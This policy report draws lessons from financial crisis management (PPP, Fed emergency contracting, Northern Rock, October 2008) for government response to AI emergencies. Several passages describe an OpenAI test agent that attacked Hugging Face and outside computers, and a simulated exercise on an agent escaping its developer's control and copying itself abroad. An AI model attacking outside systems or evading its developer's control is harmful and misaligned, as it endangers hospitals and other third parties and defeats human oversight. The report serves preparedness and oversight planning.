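Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program on March 27, 2020, to give small businesses loans that the government would forgive if they spent most of the money on wages. The Small Business Administration ran it, but the agency's main loan program normally guaranteed only about $23 billion a year. Banks began taking applications on April 3 and had committed the first $349 billion by April 16. When the program ended in 2021, private lenders had made more than 11 million loans worth about $800 billion.

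Lenders could move this fast because they had to check very little. The government guaranteed every loan in full, and lenders could rely on what borrowers certified. At first the government paid lenders 5 percent on loans of up to $350,000 and 3 percent on larger loans of up to $2 million. A bank therefore earned $1,000 on a $20,000 loan and $30,000 on a $1 million loan for similar paperwork, and many banks served their larger customers first.

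A lender also earned the same fee on a fraudulent loan as on an honest one. In 2023 the SBA's inspector general estimated that $64 billion of the loans, about 8 percent of the total, were potentially fraudulent. The SBA said the estimate was too high. Economists at the University of Texas found that suspicious loans were especially common among online lenders, which had few existing customers and made large numbers of small loans.

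Some workers would have lost their jobs if payments had been slower, so a program with no fraud might well have been worse. But in 2021 the SBA began checking applications against government records before approving them, and it could probably have done some of that from the start. An AI emergency could create a similar problem if the government paid security firms for each hospital computer system they repaired. The government would need to inspect a sample of the repairs, or the firms would have a reason to do quick, careless work.

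### The 2011 audit

The Fed paid Morgan Stanley $108.4 million for work on AIG that included assessing which parts the company might sell. AIG reimbursed the Fed. The contract was the largest of 103, worth $659.4 million in total, that the regional Reserve Banks awarded from 2008 through 2010 to run their emergency programs.

In an audit that Congress ordered in 2010, the Government Accountability Office found that the New York Fed, which awarded nearly all the contracts, had awarded almost two-thirds of them without competition. Those noncompetitive contracts accounted for 79 percent of the fees. Eight of the ten largest contracts had no competition, and the largest competitively awarded contract was worth only $26.6 million.

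The New York Fed told the auditors that it had not had time to hold competitions for contracts and that a program's success often depended on having contractors in place quickly. It also lacked the expertise to value the assets behind its loans to individual companies. In October 2008 it chose the investment manager PIMCO one day after announcing its commercial paper program. PIMCO started work at once, three weeks before the parties signed the final contract.

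Those reasons justify a short first contract but not a long one. Federal agencies must generally limit such contracts to a year. The New York Fed was exempt from that rule, and some of the largest contracts it awarded without competition could have run for ten years. Officials said the contracts let them end the work early and that reopening some of them would have brought little benefit. But the New York Fed had chosen managers for its mortgage bond purchases competitively in as little as four weeks.

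GAO found no case in which a contractor's conflict of interest undermined a program's goals, but the New York Fed might have missed one. BlackRock and PIMCO managed similar assets for other clients, whose interests could differ from the Fed's. In December 2008 the New York Fed asked 13 contractors to disclose any conflicts in writing, and only five replied. One of the five said it knew of none, but an affiliate of that firm borrowed from one of the emergency programs. The New York Fed's ethics officer found out two years later, when the Fed published the borrowers' names. Some inspections took place 12 to 14 months after the contractor began work.

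POGO, a group that monitors government spending, reported a broader complaint from Mark Calabria of the Cato Institute that the same companies kept appearing in the audit. The New York Fed preferred firms it knew because they needed less time to learn the job. That is sensible in any one emergency, but each contract also makes the firm the natural choice for the next one. According to GAO's follow-up, the New York Fed adopted a time limit for emergency contracts in 2013 and recommended a clause letting it end them once the urgency had passed.

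### When the company in trouble is the only expert

The Fed could choose among several large investment managers. When the Richmond Fed needed help with a planned rescue of Bank of America, it ruled out BlackRock because the bank owned a large stake in the firm. But an official who wants to know why an AI agent is attacking outside computers may be able to ask only its developer, which has the agent's records, the model's weights and the people who trained it. Engineers at a rival company may be just as skilled, but they have none of these.

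A cloud company can switch off the computers it rents to an AI developer without understanding the model running on them. However, it may not know which of those computers run the dangerous agent and which serve hospitals. Google also runs models in its own data centers, where no outside cloud company can switch them off. The FDIC avoids depending on a failed bank's managers by taking over the bank and keeping the staff it needs, but no American agency has a comparable power over an AI developer.

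The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is an example of this dependence. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16, 2026. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, June 26 to July 13, although nearly all the records they read were from July 7 or later. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from their report.

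The researchers had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could not read all of this, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Officials with these records would have the same difficulty, and they might have to use the developer's models to investigate the developer.

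Representative Greg Casar of Texas complained that OpenAI had given "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access", as quoted in Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The criticism is fair but leaves out that OpenAI invited the researchers back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out. The researchers also said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted in the report.

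Their need for future access is harder to correct for. The report acknowledges that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that a harsh account might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. It says this concern affected decisions about wording and redactions, but not the main conclusions. Rif Saurous of METR described the same "soft pressure" to California's senators.

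### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the pledge.

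*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is not independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics object to some evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

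Social ties are hard to avoid in a field with so few experts, so the lack of authority is the more serious problem. Bank supervisors can demand records and impose penalties, yet the Fed's supervisors at SVB still acted too late. Evaluators whom the company can dismiss at will would have less power than those supervisors had. But they might still notice problems. Someone with no stake in finishing OpenAI's hacking test might have asked more questions about the June 27 alert.

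The White House accord of September 29 was vaguer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed it and promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut dismissed the accord, which Trump had called "morally binding", because companies could stop being morally bound (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026).

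Public companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors. But American law limits what else those auditors may sell to the company, and a public board inspects them. AI evaluators have no uniform set of rules, and the science they rely on is weaker. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize from test results to other settings.

California is trying to fill some of the gaps in the rules for AI auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems for safety and risk, and another law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News. The state's November report went further, recommending that officials license the verifiers and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or expertise. It also proposed a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors, to fund a public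 cloud, CalMatters reports. If companies can decide how much auditing to buy, the surcharge would encourage them to choose quick audits by making thorough ones more expensive.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsiders | What they can see | Who can limit their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI invited them | Records that OpenAI supplied | OpenAI, through scope and redactions |
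| Embedded evaluators | The company | Ongoing access like an employee's, if the company keeps its pledge | The company |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The company | Not settled publicly by October 2026 | The company, because the accord is voluntary |
| California's verifiers, if the November proposals pass | Possibly the state | Depends on the new rules | The state, through licenses |

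### What to settle before an emergency

Fees are the easiest part to settle. The New York Fed did not know how much commercial paper it would buy in 2008, so it agreed to pay PIMCO $3 million a quarter plus 0.25 basis points of the amount outstanding. With $350 billion outstanding, the variable fee would be $8.75 million for a full quarter. With $4 billion, it would be $100,000, but the fixed fee would still pay for the staff.

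A government could pay AI investigators in a similar way, with a yearly fee for being available and a daily rate when it calls on them. Neither payment should depend on what they find. Twenty specialists at $500,000 a year each would cost $10 million, about 80 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its reported July rate. Companies could supply the money without choosing the investigators. AIG, Citigroup and Bank of America reimbursed the Reserve Banks for $257.2 million in contractor fees, but the contractors worked for the Reserve Banks.

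Liability is harder, because a small nonprofit could not survive a lawsuit from a developer whose product it had wrongly advised officials to suspend. The government should cover investigators' liability for honest mistakes they make while following its instructions, but not for recklessness or dishonesty. The developer should remain responsible for the original harm.

The law on that responsibility is unsettled. On September 29 an advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The group asked for an order against further unauthorized access rather than damages, and OpenAI called the suit meritless. Companies that help in a response, such as cloud providers or rival developers, would also want to know beforehand that they would not take on another company's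 lawsuits the way JPMorgan did.

Conflict-of-interest rules should require written disclosures before the work starts, since the New York Fed received so few after work had begun. Investigators should not own shares in the company or accept a job there for a year or two afterward. Excluding everyone with friends in the industry would leave too few people who understand the systems, so it would be more practical to publish those ties and let officials assign the investigators. A rival developer's staff could help explain a technical problem, but they should not see the company's trade secrets.

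Access matters most, and the government should be a party to the agreement so that the company can't withdraw access during an investigation. The investigators should decide which dates and records matter. METR also wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They can do both on the developer's computers, because taking copies of the weights would give thieves another target. The company could remove trade secrets from the public report but not from the version officials read.

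Employees must also be free to talk to the investigators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them said they thought the real reason was their communication with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an employee who saw the dismissals might hesitate to answer an evaluator's question. The agreement should name the staff whom investigators may call at any hour and protect them for answering. Investigators should also log in to the company's systems every few months, because an account unused since the signing may not work in an emergency.

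## What crisis simulations revealed

SVB's managers had never made a test transaction with the discount window, and on the afternoon before the bank failed, they learned how slowly its collateral would move. Governments try to find such weaknesses in advance with simulation exercises, in which people respond to an invented crisis as it unfolds, playing their own roles or someone else's.

A stress test calculates, for instance, how much a bank would lose in a deep recession. Neither a stress test nor a written plan makes anyone take a decision, so officials can have both and still not notice that two agencies each expect the other to act. The Bank of England has tried combining calculation with simulation. According to Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes system-wide stress test results* (2024), about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds, worked through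 a sudden market shock caused by geopolitical tensions. The Bank wanted to know how they would behave and whether their reactions would make the shock worse.

Some exercises train people in existing routines, and others are meant to find gaps in the arrangements. John Curry, a war-game specialist, made a similar distinction when he told a UK Parliament committee that exercises are for staff and war games are for leaders. Ruth Walters of the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, ranks the options by cost and complexity, from structured training up to a full simulation with several authorities. If nothing goes wrong in a training exercise, the staff know their jobs, but a search for gaps that finds none probably used a scenario that was too easy.

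### The British exercises before Northern Rock

Britain's Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which then regulated banks, began rehearsing for crises together in 2004. Their scenarios included a cyberattack, a flu pandemic and several financial crises, according to a National Audit Office report reproduced in Masterley (2009), *NAO report on Northern Rock*. In one of the first scenarios, a major financial institution ran short of cash. Regulators later confirmed that Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, and HBOS, a much larger bank, were central to that scenario, according to Dollars & Sense's *Failed Stress Tests...in 2004*.

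Officials noted in their write-up of the 2004 exercise that nobody had thought much about who would handle an insolvent firm whose failure would damage others, or how. British law treated a failed bank like any other bankrupt company, so its depositors might have waited months for their money.

Officials then listed the gaps and some options for filling them. But the Treasury did not consider the work a priority while the economy was doing well, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). The Treasury started a project in early 2007 and planned to publish proposals that autumn. On September 14, Northern Rock announced that it needed emergency support, and customers withdrew £4.6 billion in a few days.

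The Treasury promised on September 17 to guarantee Northern Rock's deposits, which ended the lines outside the branches, although depositors withdrew another £4.4 billion by the end of the month. The Treasury could not take over the bank, because no law allowed it and nobody had drafted one. Parliament passed an emergency act in February 2008, and the Treasury nationalized the bank on the 22nd. The permanent law followed in February 2009, about five years after the exercise.

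The Treasury also found that Northern Rock closed accounts by hand, a problem that a discussion of legal powers would have missed. The bank estimated that repaying all its depositors would take 10 to 12 weeks, with mistakes in about a quarter of cases, which was one reason the Treasury ruled out winding it down. Officials could have discovered the problem in an afternoon by asking the bank to produce a list of payments for the following Monday.

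Edward Leigh, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the rescue, said the Treasury's lack of preparedness had been evident since 2004 "but nothing much was done", according to The Independent's *MPs attack Treasury's Northern Rock failings over Rock*. The regulators said in their defense that they had designed the exercise to find weak regulatory practices, not to predict which bank would fail. That is reasonable, but the exercise did find a weak regulatory practice. The Treasury had other crises to plan for, and any government that runs good exercises will probably find more gaps than it can close at once, but drafting a bill would have taken few resources.

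The National Audit Office recommended that after each exercise, officials agree on an action plan with target dates and check progress against it. In March 2015 another committee of MPs was still asking the Treasury to hold war games with the Bank of England and the new conduct regulator (UK Parliament's *Treasury has not learned a key lesson of 2007 crash*). A Treasury spokeswoman replied that the MPs had "entirely missed the point" and that the government had learned the lessons of the crisis, according to The Herald's *Key financial lessons not learned*.

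### Exercises between countries

Large banks operate in many countries, so governments have also rehearsed together.

| Date | Who took part | Invented crisis |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | The heads of the American and British treasuries, central banks and main financial regulators | A large British bank with American operations fails, and so does an American bank with a British presence |
| January 2019 | 31 authorities from eight Nordic and Baltic countries and the European Union | Fictitious financial firms in the region get into trouble |
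| June 2019 | 24 financial authorities from the G7 countries | Malware infects a component that many financial firms use |
| April 2024 | 23 financial authorities from the G7 countries, and private firms | Large cyberattacks hit financial firms in all seven countries |
| February 2025 | Central banks, supervisors and deposit insurers from Morocco, Mauritania, Tunisia and a monetary union of eight West African countries | A Moroccan banking group with seven foreign subsidiaries fails |

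The 2014 participants included Janet Yellen, then chair of the Fed, and Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England. The official release, *U.S. and U.K. officials meet to discuss key components for the resolution*, describes a high-level discussion that built on more detailed simulations by their staff. Private Banker International reported that the scenario used no real bank. According to the Bank of England's *U.S., European officials to hold planned coordination exercise on cross-border resolution planning* (2016), senior officials held a follow-up in October 2016 that added the euro area's authorities, after a staff-level exercise earlier that year.

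The governments named the participants in 2014 but did not list any gaps they had found. The Single Resolution Board's *Statement regarding Nordic-Baltic financial crisis simulation, January 2019* (2019) also omits the findings, though the Nordic and Baltic authorities promised to study the lessons and hold regular exercises. Confidentiality probably makes officials more willing to take part and admit mistakes, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone corrected them.

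The organizers of the 2025 exercise published much more about it, in the Financial Stability Institute's *Cross-border crisis simulation exercise in Northwest Africa* (2025). Governors and other senior officials had to respond to the decline of a fictional bank, Banque Soleil. In the final round, an international bank offered to buy the whole group. Most of the authorities thought this was the best outcome, and the organizers had given no country a better offer for its local subsidiary. But some authorities preferred to sell their subsidiary to a domestic bank, the sale of the group failed, and the authorities broke the group up.

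The authorities had talked to one another from the start, but mostly to exchange news and report decisions they had already made. They discussed a joint strategy only at the peak of the crisis. Few of them considered the group's service company, which supplied essential services to all but two of the subsidiaries, so breaking up the group would almost certainly have disrupted banks they meant to keep open. The Financial Stability Institute thinks earlier coordination might have helped, but admits that differences between national laws could still have prevented a joint solution.

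Authorities with a detailed playbook (written steps for each stage of a crisis) did better in the simulations. In one country, they chose early measures more systematically than the others and examined the bank's own plans in more detail. In another comparison, authorities with playbooks responded to rumors sooner, while the rest spent much of their time working out how to communicate with the public. This is weak evidence for playbooks, because countries that write them may also have more staff or better managers.

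Other organizers describe the same mistakes. Toronto Centre, a nonprofit that trains financial supervisors, has run more than 120 exercises since 2008 and usually sends participants between 50 and 100 messages in each. Its *Lessons for Supervisory Authorities from Crisis Simulation Exercises* (2022) reports that participants often wait for more information until it is too late, and that some made decisions alone even when the law required them to consult another authority. The World Bank's *When Financial Crises Attacks*, based on more than 20 exercises, adds that authorities share information far more often than they analyze it together, and that their public statements sometimes contradict each other.

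These organizations run exercises and have an interest in recommending more of them. But they worked in different countries and used different scenarios, so one badly designed exercise is unlikely to have produced the pattern.

### Cyber exercises in London

In November 2013 the Bank of England and other authorities ran Waking Shark II, an exercise in which about 220 people from the financial industry and government responded to several days of simulated cyberattacks. Participants found that no single organization was in charge of communication across the industry, and the British Bankers' Association, a trade group, agreed to take on the job. This gap was easier to close than the one from 2004, probably because it didn't require an act of Parliament.

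The Bank of England's 2024 Cyber Stress Test asked firms to deal with a suspected attack that disrupted the settlement of transactions, then a confirmed attack, then a longer one. According to Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, firms were good at modeling scenarios and responding to them, but did not fully understand how their own disruption could threaten the financial system or what limits the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had set on such disruption. A firm could therefore manage its own recovery well while making a decision that harmed others.

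### Whether rehearsals improve the response

The best British evidence comes from Bradford & Bingley, another mortgage lender, which got into trouble in September 2008. The Treasury acted much faster than it had over Northern Rock. The National Audit Office says this was because officials had been watching the company and had considered similar options a year earlier, and because the emergency act was already in force. These advantages all came from the real crisis. If officials had acted on the 2004 exercise, they might have been as well prepared for Northern Rock.

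The effect of exercises in general is hard to measure because governments that hold them may be better prepared for other reasons, and serious crises are rare. An exercise may also succeed without anyone noticing, when officials fix a problem before it causes trouble.

Repeating an exercise with the same authorities would be more informative, because organizers could measure whether officials reached a decision faster a year later. Published reports rarely allow that comparison. Earlier work by the Financial Stability Institute, such as its *Cross-border crisis simulation exercise in sub-Saharan Africa* (2023), involved a different region.

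There is good evidence that exercises find gaps, but little evidence that they lead governments to close them. The World Bank noticed that officials were more willing to fix problems when they saw an exercise as a drill they had requested than as a test imposed on them. This suggests letting agencies request their own exercises, although the agencies that most need them may never ask.

Exercises can also prepare officials for the wrong crisis. Pandemic flu topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease, such as COVID-19, that people could spread without symptoms.

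### Preparing for AI crises that nobody can predict

Mengesha and colleagues tried to reduce this problem for AI in their August 2026 planning study by asking which government capabilities would be useful in many different crises, without estimating how likely each crisis was. They wrote 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control over an AI system, AI-assisted concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks.

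One group of scenario designers used combinations of features to avoid choosing only the scenarios they found most interesting. For loss of control, the features were whether the dangerous capability was concentrated or widespread, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had improved itself, which gave eight combinations. American planners who made a similar list in the 2000s did not do this, and 12 of their 15 scenarios were about terrorism.

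The team defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as cutting off a model's deployment. It listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13. For each scenario, raters asked whether each capability was needed, whether a government could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. They then scored its effectiveness and its side effects from one to three. Finally, they compared several rules a government might use to set priorities.

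Mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every scoring rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change a crisis's outcome without severe side effects. Under that rule, mobilizing institutions qualified in only 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a deployed model. Coordination helps a little in almost every scenario but rarely stops the harm.

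The raters may have ranked coordination too high. For each capability, they assumed that the ones it depended on earlier in the response were missing, but that the ones it handed off to later were available. They therefore rated coordination as if the government had engineers and legal powers to coordinate. In loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government with only coordination would still fail.

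Mengesha and colleagues did not run a simulation. Raters can judge that an agency should be able to trace an AI agent, but they cannot find out whether anyone there will respond to a call. The recommendation to name a lead agency for each type of crisis is still sensible, because it takes almost no resources.

In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia to practice responding to an invented attack on an AI system. It held a second exercise that September, and in January 2025 it turned the exercises into a playbook on how companies and governments can voluntarily share information about AI incidents. But the playbook is mainly about attacks on AI systems, and sharing information does not give anyone the power to stop an AI agent.

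Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, have proposed a plan for companies whose released models cause harm. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) summarizes its four stages as preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. During execution, a company could block particular users, limit how often people use the model, turn off a feature, ban certain uses, or shut the model down.

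Limits on customers would have done little to stop the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack came from OpenAI's own tests. A company whose emergency plan relies on such limits could discover this gap by trying out the plan in an exercise.

### A four-hour exercise on an uncontained agent

Suppose a government runs a simulation on a Saturday morning to test whether it could deal with an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control. Players in separate rooms represent the government, the developer, a cloud company and a group of hospitals. The government's players are the people who would make its decisions in a real emergency. Organizers play everyone else, including journalists and foreign officials, and give each room information that the others lack.

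| Time | What the players learn | Decision they have to make |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The cloud company reports that a customer's machines are attacking outside computers. The traffic looks like the work of an AI agent | Which agency is in charge, and who has to be woken up? |
| 0:20 | The developer thinks it is a harmless test and wants two hours to check | Should officials wait, and what would make them act sooner? |
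| 0:50 | The cloud company can switch off the machines, but three hospitals depend on the same ones | Should it cut them off now, and who warns the hospitals? |
| 1:30 | The developer's lawyer asks for a written order and its legal basis | Which law applies, and who signs? |
| 2:10 | A second copy of the agent is running on computers abroad | Whom do officials call, and what evidence may they share? |
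| 2:45 | A journalist has the story and will publish in 15 minutes | What do officials tell the public, and who speaks? |
| 3:20 | The attacks have stopped, and the developer wants to restart its other agents | What evidence is enough, and who judges it? |

If the players have not decided by the next message, the organizers should let the agent continue and record that the group missed its chance to act. This would expose the habit of over-analyzing that Toronto Centre has often seen.

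They should also not let participants use powers that do not exist. When the lawyer proposes an order, he should have to name the section of the law that allows it, as Swagel wanted academics to do. American officials would probably get stuck here, because no law clearly lets them give that order. They would have to ask the developer to cooperate and work out what to do if it refused. If everyone pretended the order was legal, the exercise would not reveal this gap in the law.

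Players should do as much of the actual work as possible, including writing the order and calling the real emergency numbers. They should tell whoever answers that it is an exercise. The hospitals should try to run a ward's schedule without the AI system at a time when a mistake would not hurt patients. Northern Rock's account records show that an option can look fine to officials until somebody asks how long it would take.

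Some exercises should turn out to be false alarms. The same opening messages could come from a security company testing its own computers with permission. If the agent were at fault in every exercise, officials would learn to switch systems off without checking first, and that habit would harm the hospitals in a real incident.

After a simulation, the organizers should separate mistakes that more practice would correct from gaps that need money, staff or a new law. Each gap needs a named official and a deadline. The details can stay confidential until somebody closes the gap, but an auditor or a legislative committee should have the full list and ask about it every few months. Officials cannot promise when a legislature will pass a law, but they can draft the bill and keep it ready. The British Treasury had no such bill ready when depositors lined up outside Northern Rock.

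## Acting across borders: October 2008

A government that did well in such an exercise could still be unable to act if the agent were running on computers abroad. Finance ministers and central bankers faced a similar problem in October 2008. Within ten days, governments that had been drawing deposits away from one another were rescuing their banks in much the same way.

Governments coordinate when they decide what to do partly by agreement. Acting at the same time requires little trust, because central banks that cut interest rates together only have to agree on when to do it. Using the same method, such as buying shares in their own banks, requires governments to agree on what has gone wrong, but each still spends its own money. Sharing the cost is much harder, because one country's taxpayers then pay for another country's losses.

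### From rivalry to a common method

Ireland's guarantee of September 30 gave savers in Britain a reason to move their money to Irish banks. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, criticized it, but on October 5 she promised German savers that their deposits were safe. The British government had no warning and tried to find out that evening whether her promise was legally binding. It was a political promise that Germany never put into law. Within a day Denmark had guaranteed all deposits in its banks, and Sweden had doubled its insurance limit.

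| Date | Who acted | What they did | How far they coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 5 | Germany | Promised savers that their deposits were safe | Not at all |
| October 8 | Britain | Offered banks up to £50 billion of capital and guarantees for about £250 billion of new debt | Not at all |
| October 8 | Central banks of the United States, the euro area, Britain, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland | Cut interest rates, most by half a percentage point | Same time |
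| October 10 | Finance ministers and central bankers of the G7, seven large rich economies | Promised to use "all available tools" to keep important banks from failing | Same aims |
| October 12 | Leaders of the 15 euro countries | Agreed that governments would guarantee new bank debt and could buy bank shares | Same method |
| October 14 | United States | Announced $250 billion for bank shares and a guarantee of new bank debt | Same method |

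The common method came largely from Britain. Prime Minister Gordon Brown joined the start of the Paris meeting on October 12, although Britain did not use the euro, and the leaders agreed to a plan much like his. The next day Germany announced a program of up to €500 billion and France one of €360 billion. The British example probably hurried the Americans more than it persuaded them, since the Treasury's "Break the Glass" memo had included buying shares since the spring.

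Each government still set its own terms for putting capital into banks. Britain charged banks 12 percent a year on its preference shares and ended up owning most of Royal Bank of Scotland. The US Treasury charged 5 percent at first and took no ordinary voting shares.

Governments mostly refused to share the cost. A proposal in early October for a European rescue fund of about €300 billion failed within days because Germany opposed it. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg did agree on September 28 to put €11.2 billion into Fortis, a bank that operated in all three. Five days later the Dutch government bought the Dutch parts for €16.8 billion, and the joint rescue collapsed.

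The Fed's supply of dollars was the closest thing to a shared resource. Foreign banks had borrowed dollars, which their own central banks could not create. Since December 2007 the Fed had lent dollars to some of those central banks through swap lines, taking their currencies as security. On October 13 it removed the limits on how much the central banks of the euro area, Britain and Switzerland could borrow. The loans reached more than $580 billion in December, and the Fed lost nothing on them. Each foreign central bank chose which of its banks to lend to and bore the loss if one failed to repay.

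### The freeze on Icelandic assets

On the morning of the joint rate cut, Britain froze the British assets of Landsbanki, a failed Icelandic bank. About 300,000 people in Britain had put more than £4 billion into its online Icesave accounts. Iceland had moved its own residents' deposits into new banks, and its deposit insurance fund could not pay the foreign savers.

The Treasury acted under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. The law let the Treasury freeze assets, even without a link to terrorism, if it reasonably believed that a foreign government or resident was likely to harm the British economy. But for a time the Treasury's website listed Landsbanki alongside al-Qaeda and the Taliban.

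British regulators also closed the London subsidiary of Kaupthing, Iceland's largest bank, that day. The closure put the parent company in default on some of its own loans, and Iceland took it over on October 9. Icelanders still argue about whether Kaupthing would have survived otherwise.

Britain had reason to hurry because, according to Lehman's British administrators, the firm had moved about $8 billion from London to New York shortly before it failed. Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, also believed after a phone call with his Icelandic counterpart that Iceland did not intend to pay British savers, though the Icelandic minister remembered the call differently. Britain paid the savers itself. In 2013 a European court ruled that Iceland had not broken its obligations, and by early 2016 Landsbanki's remaining assets had covered the insured amounts.

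Britain and Iceland were NATO allies whose only dispute was over one bank's money, but Britain's use of a legal power written for other purposes turned a disagreement over a phone call into a diplomatic crisis. If a foreign company's AI agent attacked hospitals, officials would have similar powers to freeze that company's assets or block its services. They could easily mistake a company that had lost control of its agent for one that had ordered the attack.

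### How lenders responded

Aït-Sahalia, Andritzky and colleagues (2010) studied how lending between banks reacted to policy announcements in the United States, Britain, the euro area and Japan in *Market Response to Policy Initiatives during the Global Financial Crisis*. They measured the gap between LIBOR and the overnight index swap rate. LIBOR was the rate at which large banks said they could borrow from one another, often for three months. The overnight index swap rate shows what investors expect overnight loans to cost over the same period.

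An overnight loan carries little risk, so the gap is roughly what lenders charge for the risk that, within the three months, the bank will fail or they will need the cash themselves. For dollar loans, the gap was about 0.1 percentage points before the crisis and about 3.6 on October 10, 2008. On a three-month loan of $100 million, that raised the extra charge from about $25,000 to $900,000.

The gap tended to shrink after governments announced interest rate cuts, emergency lending, guarantees of bank debt or new capital for banks. It grew after ad hoc rescues of individual banks, and the harm spread to other countries. In the version that Aït-Sahalia and colleagues published in 2012, new capital had the most significant effect, and letting a bank fail also widened the gap.

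In a summary on VoxEU, Aït-Sahalia and colleagues concluded that coordinated interventions had been far more effective than ad hoc ones. This is weaker evidence for cooperation between countries than it sounds. In slides presented in June 2010, they asked whether governments should rescue individual banks or design programs for the whole system, and one country could design such a program alone. Single rescues also happen when a bank is about to collapse, so lenders may have been reacting to the bad news rather than to the rescue.

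The October announcements are especially hard to separate because so many came within ten days. The study also measured only the immediate reaction, which the team said could not replace a full evaluation.

LIBOR itself was unreliable, since it depended on what banks reported about their own borrowing costs. In his conference slides, *Comment on "Market Response to Policy Initiatives During the Global Financial Crisis"*, Frankel (2010) noted the worry that banks were manipulating the rate, but thought they had stopped soon after a newspaper exposed it in April 2008. He was too optimistic, as Barclays admitted in 2012 that it had understated its borrowing costs during the crisis, including after that article. The study he was discussing got similar results with other measures of distress, so LIBOR's unreliability matters less for its findings.

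### Why governments could match one another

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, credits the 2008 response to four conditions: the harm was symmetric, institutions already existed, officials agreed on the cause, and a few people had the authority to act. The paper overstates the symmetry when it says all major economies faced banking failures, because no large Canadian or Chinese bank failed. But enough major economies were in trouble at the same time to make the comparison with AI useful.

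By October 2008, central bank governors had been meeting regularly in Basel for decades. Bernanke and Mervyn King of the Bank of England had worked in adjoining offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1983. Government AI safety institutes in several allied countries already test models together, so their officials would at least know whom to call in an emergency. American and Chinese officials, however, held their first formal dialogue on AI under their trade talks only in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

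Countries shared losses in 2008, so one country's rescue helped the others. For example, money the Fed lent to AIG went to French and German banks. An AI agent that spread across the internet, or a pathogen designed with AI, would also threaten every country. A Chinese group's theft of an American model would not, nor would an accident that damaged only one country's hospitals.

In October 2008, competition pushed governments toward the same policy, because a country that did not copy its neighbors' guarantees could lose deposits to them. With AI, competition discourages countries from copying a neighbor's pause, because those that don't pause gain customers and catch up.

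Chinese experts at a Hong Kong forum in early December 2026 rejected calls from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down AI, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute on AI strategy, said powerful people with interests at stake should not set the pace, but he favored safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

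The length of a pause therefore matters. A country with a three-month lead would lose about a thirteenth of it in a one-week pause and all of it in a three-month pause. Governments could plausibly agree to stop a particular system for a few days after an accident, even if they would never agree to stop development.

Every government in the October plans had a central bank that could lend and a treasury that could buy shares. A rate cut was easy to check because traders saw it within minutes. But it is hard to tell from outside a data center whether a company has actually stopped training a model. Wilkinson and colleagues think that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home.

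The United States and China also have different legal powers. China has its four-phase emergency system and registers models before release, while no American law clearly allows the government to order a system shut down.

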